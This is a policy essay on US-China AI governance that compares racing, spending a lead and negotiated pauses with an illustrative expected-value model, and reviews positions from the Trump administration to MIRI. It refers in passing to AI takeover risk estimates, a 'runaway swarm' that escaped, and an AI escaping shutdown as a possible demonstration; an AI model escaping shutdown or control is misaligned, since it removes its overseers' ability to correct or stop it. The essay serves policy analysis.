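EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the leaders were still far apart in Shenzhen, where Xi asked for coordination on safety and for human control of AI. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

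The incident channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway swarm for an attack by the other, but it can't verify anything, since each government chooses what to report. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public statement says who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Still, the MIRI team's own staged plan begins with confidence-building and transparency, so the channel could be a first step towards something stronger.

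The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. So far this is only Britain's proposal, and no other country has accepted a text. It helps that the G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so Trump could block anything that looks like global regulation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, which could leave Britain asking other countries for independent checks that its own law doesn't require.

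### Abuse of monitoring, the American lead and war

A system that tracks chips, training runs and researchers could help a government control its citizens. The MIRI team accepts this but thinks the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This reply is more convincing to people who fear a coup at home than to those who expect AI to spread gradually, since the latter would be accepting certain surveillance to avoid a dictatorship they think unlikely. The risk of abuse depends heavily on what inspectors watch, since a register of large data centres threatens hardly anyone's privacy, but regular interviews with scientists could easily turn into intimidation. The team suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. It also argues that without limits on research, ordinary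 home computers might eventually become dangerous, and monitoring those would be far more intrusive.

Whether a halt would cost the United States its lead depends partly on what "lead" means. When the halt began, American companies would still have the better models, and Chinese companies couldn't legally train new ones to match them. But the United States would lose the chance to turn a lead of months into a much larger one. China would object that the halt kept it in second place. It might ask for access to American models or a share of the computing power in return for signing, and an American who thinks racing would probably end in catastrophe should be willing to concede quite a lot to get its agreement.

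Enforcement is more dangerous. The coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, but members could then try to disrupt a project by other means. This might work against a small country, but against China or the United States it comes close to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, with the same risk of war. A treaty improves the odds in one respect, because both sides know in advance what counts as a violation and inspectors can supply evidence. If inspectors find a banned training run early, the other side can demand an explanation or impose sanctions before going further, but if they find it late, a frightened government may think it has only days to act.

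A halt that leaves the chips in place makes this worse, since a country that quits the halt can start training almost at once. Dismantling the chips and the factories might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but it would also take away the AI that people already use. The MIRI team chose to keep the chips and factories as a political compromise.

### What each design needs from domestic law

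| Design | Laws it needs at home |
|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training limits, a chip register, access for foreign inspectors, limits on research, protection for whistleblowers |
| AI Futures sequence | Power to stop AI research at every company quickly and restart it slowly, then whatever the deal requires |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rules on where companies put data centres and what they reveal about them |
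| Joint laboratory | Public money, a merger of competitors, exemptions from antitrust law and export controls |
| Rideout | Budgets for defence and security standards for AI companies and infrastructure |
| Incident channel | A duty to tell the national government about serious incidents |

The MIRI draft would face the most obstacles in domestic law. In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and courts might strike down limits on publishing research for violating free speech. Rideout would face the fewest obstacles, because it mostly requires the government to spend money.

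Existing state laws help with only a small part of this, because they have companies report incidents to state authorities rather than the federal government. If another swarm escaped, the federal government might have to rely on a company to volunteer the information it should share with China. A federal duty to report incidents and a register of large chip clusters would be useful under most of these designs. Congress could pass both before China agreed to anything, and neither would slow American developers much.

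## Compare the policies under four sets of beliefs

A country can slow down by the length of its lead without anyone's permission, but a longer pause needs partners who might cheat. The choice between them depends on a few beliefs, and the illustrative calculation below helps show which ones matter. Most of its numbers are guesses. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk by judgement, and the nine-month lead is at the top of the range that measurements of released models support.

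### The base case

Suppose that:

- The country is nine months ahead of its rival.
- At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 15%.
- Each year of delay halves that chance.
- Coming first safely is worth 1, coming second safely is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −10.

If the chance of catastrophe is p, coming first has an expected value of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Coming second has an expected value of −(1 − p) − 10p, or −1 − 9p. There are four cases to score:

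1. *Full speed.* The country keeps its lead and comes first, with a 15% risk. The score is 1 − 11 × 0.15 = −0.65.
2. *Spending the lead.* It waits nine months and still just comes first. The risk falls to 0.15 × 0.5^0.75, or 8.9%, and the score is 1 − 11 × 0.0892 = 0.02.
3. *A two-year pause that everyone keeps.* The risk falls to 0.15 × 0.5², or 3.75%, and the score is 1 − 11 × 0.0375 = 0.59.
4. *A two-year pause that the rival ignores.* The rival overtakes at full speed, so the risk is 15% again and the country comes second. The score is −1 − 9 × 0.15 = −2.35.

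If the chance that the pause holds is q, agreeing to it is worth 0.59q − 2.35(1 − q). That is better than spending the lead (0.02) when q is above about 81%, and better than full speed (−0.65) when q is above 58%. So if q is 70%, the pause is better than full speed but worse than spending the lead.

Spending the lead looks safer here than it would be in practice. A country that waits nine months ends up level with its rival, and it may have misjudged how far ahead it was. In the base case, spending the lead is better than full speed only if the chance of losing the race this way is below 28%. Two level countries have roughly even odds, so a sensible government would keep a few months of its lead. If it spends only six of its nine months, the score is −0.17, still well above −0.65.

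### How sure a government must be that a pause will hold

The 81% applies if nobody notices the cheating until it is too late. Suppose the government finds out after four months. It still has five months of its lead, and if it uses those too, it has delayed by nine months in total and scores 0.02, the same as if it had never signed. A pause that fails early therefore leaves it no worse off than acting alone. If the government has a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time, it needs to be only 68% sure that the pause will hold. If it has a 90% chance, 29% is enough.

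Other assumptions change the threshold too. The table below goes back to cheating that nobody catches.

| Change to the base case | Score for spending the lead | How likely the pause must be to hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 81% |
| Lead of six months | −0.17 | 74% |
| Risk of 25% at full speed | −0.64 | 73% |
| Catastrophe worth −100 | −8.01 | 60% |
| Delay removes 10% of the risk a year | −0.52 | 91% |
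| Delay removes 90% of the risk a year | 0.71 | 92% |

The last two rows show that an agreement of this length is most useful when safety work is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, two years of it achieve too little to justify the risk of betrayal. If it is very fast, the country gets most of the benefit from its own nine months and hardly needs the agreement. A much longer agreement could still be worthwhile if progress is slow.

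*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a more detailed model with much more pessimistic assumptions and gets similar results. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% under racing, 29% if the leader alone pauses for as long as it can, and 6.7% under a two-year mutual pause that everyone keeps. With those probabilities and the values used here, the pause has to be about 71% likely to hold. The follower in that model starts six months behind but needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped, so a leader can pause for longer than the length of its lead before being overtaken.

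The rival can make the same calculation. If it keeps the pause, it comes second at low risk and scores −1 − 9 × 0.0375 = −1.34. If it cheats and gets away with it, it comes first at full-speed risk and scores −0.65. The rival therefore has a reason to cheat in the base case, and a government that only hopes for 81% probably won't get it.

But the government can change this. A rival that cheats and gets caught in time scores about −1.80, so it does better to keep the pause if the chance of getting caught in time is above 60%. Alternatively, the agreement could make second place more attractive, for example with a share of the computing power or access to the winner's models. If coming second safely is worth more than about −0.29 to the rival, instead of −1, it prefers to keep the pause even without monitoring.

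### Four changes of belief

None of these scores includes the value lost by waiting. Where that loss matters below, it is 0.05 for nine months of delay, a twentieth of the value of a safe win.

| Belief | Full speed | Spend the lead | Pause that holds | Pause that the rival ignores | The number that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | −0.65 | 0.02 | 0.59 | −2.35 | An 81% chance that the pause holds |
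| Time doesn't reduce the risk | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −2.35 | A 4% fall in risk per year |
| The main danger is a hostile state | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.86 | −10 | A 2% chance that slowing loses the race |
| The main danger is misuse of models anyone can copy | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −2.35 | About half the risk coming from models the government can hold back |
| Catastrophe is very unlikely | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −1.01 | A 1.1% risk at full speed |

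*Time doesn't reduce the risk.* Alignment may be too hard for a few years to make a difference, or perhaps nobody uses the extra time for safety work. Delay then does only harm, so full speed is better than every kind of delay. But even slightly effective safety work can reverse this. With a delay cost of 0.05, spending the lead is worthwhile once safety work removes 4% of the remaining risk a year.

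Another option is a permanent halt. If neither country ever builds the AI, neither wins or loses, so the halt scores 0. That is better than full speed whenever the risk is above 1/11, or 9.1%. At a risk of 15%, trying for a halt beats full speed only if the halt is at least about 72% likely to hold. People who believe that time doesn't help can therefore favor opposite policies, because someone who puts the risk at 5% should go ahead, while someone who puts it at 15% should look hard for a ban.

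Most people who have estimated how much extra time would reduce the risk think it helps, though some expect it to help slowly. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a 75% risk of an AI takeover if developers make almost no effort to prevent it, and 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. If the extra time alone explained the difference, each year would remove about 21% of the remaining risk. But the plans also differ in how hard people try, so time explains only part of the difference.

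*The main danger is a hostile state.* In this row, losing to the rival is as bad as a catastrophe (−10), and the risk at full speed is only 5%. Spending the lead still scores higher than full speed if the country is certain to come first anyway. But that advantage disappears if waiting raises the chance of losing by even 2 percentage points, and a government that lets its rival catch up can hardly be 98% sure of winning. So in practice this belief favours full speed, or giving up only a small part of the lead.

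The same person should want a longer lead. If the lead grows from nine months to a year and the other numbers stay as they are in the base case, using it to slow down scores 0.18 instead of 0.02. That gain makes better security and export controls worthwhile as ways to lengthen the lead.

*The main danger is misuse of models that anyone can copy.* If terrorists can download a model that is good enough for an attack, holding back a better one doesn't stop them, so all three scores are −0.65. The scores are the same as when time doesn't help, but here money could go to other defences. A programme of vaccines, software repairs and DNA screening that cut the risk by a fifth would raise the score to −0.32 at any speed of AI development.

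For a nine-month slowdown to do as well as that programme, about half of the risk would have to come from models that the government can delay. This half includes foreign models if the slowdown would delay them too because their developers copy American ones. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, and most users aren't dangerous, but the figure suggests that many dangerous users would have an alternative to American models.

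*Catastrophe is very unlikely.* The sceptics in Tetlock's forecasting exercise put the risk at 0.1%. At that risk, spending the lead gains less than 0.005, so almost any loss from delay outweighs it. If the loss is 0.05, slowing becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 1.1%. The two-year pause is even harder to justify, because it would have to be 99.8% likely to hold to be better than spending the lead.

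### What a demonstration would have to change

In the base case, each percentage point added to the chance of catastrophe lowers a policy's value by 0.11. A pause that is sure to hold is worth 0.57 more than spending the lead. So even a demonstration that was certain to produce such a pause could justify raising the risk by only about 5 points, from 15% to 20%.

A partial success may justify much less. Suppose the demonstration raises the chance that a pause will hold from 40% to 75%. That is still below the 81% threshold, so the government should still spend its lead and has taken the extra risk for nothing. If the demonstration raises the chance from 60% to 90%, the pause becomes the best choice and is worth about 0.29. That gain would justify about 2.5 extra points of risk. With the 11% chance of success derived earlier from the five premises, the limit is about 0.6 points.

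The limit is higher for someone who thinks the only alternative is full speed, because compared with full speed, a pause that holds gains 1.24 and could justify 11 points. This may be why the argument appeals to people who have given up on every other policy. But a government that can accelerate to frighten people, and then stop, can also use its lead to slow down.

A demonstration could also be used to change the risk estimate of a government that doesn't believe in the danger. The sceptics predicted that an AI escaping shutdown would move their estimate to 1%, but that wouldn't quite be enough to make a nine-month slowdown worthwhile on the numbers used here. Detecting cheats works better, at least in theory, because it lowers the required confidence in a pause without adding to the risk.

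### Where real positions fall

Hardly anyone in the public argument states all of these numbers, but what people say and recommend narrows them down.

| Position | Risk at full speed | What delay does | Harm from a rival's win | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Close to zero | Mostly loses ground | Very large | Full speed with voluntary rules |
| Amodei | Serious | Reduces the risk greatly within a year or two | Very large | Spend the lead, and lengthen it |
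| AI Futures Project | Above 50% | Reduces the risk over many years | Large, but smaller than the risk from AI itself | Pause first, then seek a long agreement |
| Supporters of a ban | Above 50% for some | Too little, too late | Hardly matters if either side's superintelligence kills everyone | No superintelligence |
| Sceptics | Around 0.1% | Postpones the benefits | Ordinary commercial loss | Full speed with ordinary regulation |

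*The Trump administration.* Trump has called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Taken literally, this implies a risk well below 1.1%, at which full speed is the best policy even without considering China. The administration hasn't acted entirely as if the risk were zero, since it agreed to an incident channel with Beijing.

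An official who accepted the 15% would need a different defence of the same policy. Even if losing to China were as bad as extinction, slowing by nine months would have to add about 7 percentage points to the chance of losing to justify not slowing down. Leavy comes close to this position by arguing that the race has two finish lines, superintelligence and the open-weight model that everybody else builds on. China is already ahead on the second. This is a fair warning about commercial influence, but it doesn't show that a few months' delay in training would give China a decisive advantage.

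*Amodei.* Amodei wants an extra year or two and fears Chinese domination. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so he presumably puts the chance that a long pause would hold well below 81%. Together these beliefs lead almost exactly to the second option in the calculation.

Spending nine months on safety work still leaves an 8.9% risk, which few people would call "very small". To cut the risk from 15% to 1% in that time, safety work would have to remove 97% of the remaining risk each year. Amodei's position therefore depends heavily on a longer lead than the present one, or on a much lower starting risk. It makes sense that Anthropic wants tighter export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation.

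Amodei also says what would change his mind. If Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, it would stop.

**The AI Futures Project.** *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes its figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from this group. In *AI 2040*, the group proposes Plan A, a deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's designers, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

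If ten years of delay cut the risk from 75% to 15%, safety work removes about 15% of the remaining risk each year, so nine months of it achieve very little. Full speed scores −7.25, spending the lead scores −6.31, and a ten-year agreement that holds scores −0.65. Getting overtaken scores −7.75, hardly worse than full speed. Someone with these beliefs should therefore prefer the agreement even if it has only a 20% chance of holding. This explains why the group would pause before it has a deal, which looks reckless to anyone who starts with a risk estimate of 15%.

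The plan's designers put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5% to 20%. That estimate is about what governments will do, not whether an agreement would hold once they had signed it. Kokotajlo himself calls the plan "playing Russian roulette with everyone" and prefers it because he thinks every alternative is worse. On the scale used here, an outright halt that held would score 0, which is better than Plan A. The plan partly allows for this by letting the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

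*Supporters of a ban.* Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that MIRI researchers expect human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. That implies a risk above 50%. At exactly 50%, full speed scores −4.5 and getting overtaken during a halt scores −5.5. A permanent halt then needs only about an 18% chance of holding to beat full speed, compared with 72% when the risk was 15%.

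A supporter of a ban doesn't have to be as pessimistic as MIRI. Bensinger and colleagues quote two estimates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. He suggested telling governments that there was a 10% chance of extinction in the next 20 years, and on another occasion he put the existential risk at more than 50%. Even the lower figure is just above 9.1%, the threshold above which a halt that holds is better than full speed. But at a risk of 10%, a slowdown that reduces the risk is harder to beat than full speed, so someone who chooses the ban also has to believe that safety work will be slow.

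*Sceptics* recommend nearly the same speed as Trump for a different reason. Coming second might be worth 0.8 to them instead of −1, so they have little reason to hurry.

The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, which puts it between the sceptics and the pessimists. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using their figure instead of 75% reduces the benefit of a common limit on research from 69 percentage points to 21. The limit is still well worth having, but a government should give up less for an agreement.

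### A checklist of faulty inferences

Any of these mistakes can produce a confident conclusion from a perfectly reasonable threat model.

1. *Assuming powerful AI when counting the prize but weak AI when counting the danger.* A system that can defeat a nuclear power needs a risk estimate to match. Someone can fear both a runaway AI and an obedient one in hostile hands, but should give each a probability.

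2. *Treating the rival's conduct as fixed.* In the base case, the rival cheats if second place is worth −1 and nobody is watching. It keeps its word if second place is worth −0.2, or if the chance of getting caught in time is 70%. A forecast that "China will race" is incomplete without the inspections and the offer it assumes.

3. *Going straight from "they would cheat" to "we should race".* A pause that the rival ignores is worse than full speed. But a government that doesn't trust its rival can still slow down within its lead, which in the base case is better than both.

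4. *Treating the lead as fixed.* Security, export controls and spare compute can all change it, so the number of months in the calculation is partly a result of policy.

5. *Assuming that safety improves at the same rate at any speed.* Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect less safety work to be complete at every level of capability if a country races. They add that much of this work consists of finding out when a system is becoming dangerous, which is of little use to a developer who can't hold back whatever the answer is. The opposite mistake is to assume that a pause halves the risk each year whether or not anyone does the work.

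6. *Counting the delay of a project as the delay of the danger.* If Anthropic's six-week postponement gains three days, it lowers the 15% risk only to about 14.9%. The six weeks belong in a press release and the three days belong in the calculation.

7. *Comparing one policy's best case with another's worst.* A safe victory (1) looks wonderful beside a betrayed pause (−2.35), and a pause that holds (0.59) looks wonderful beside extinction (−10). Both comparisons leave out the probabilities.

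8. *Assuming that a broken agreement returns everyone to the start.* Because of the overhang, Kokotajlo thinks, developers might resume with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the data centres built after the deal if it collapses. An agreement without some such provision may deserve a failure score well below −2.35.

9. *Giving every safe victory full marks.* The designers of Plan A warn that if companies do align a superintelligence, a tiny group of people may control the only ones in existence for some months. Someone who thinks this would usually end badly might value a safe win at 0.2 instead of 1. A permanent halt that holds then beats full speed at any risk above 2%, compared with 9.1% before.
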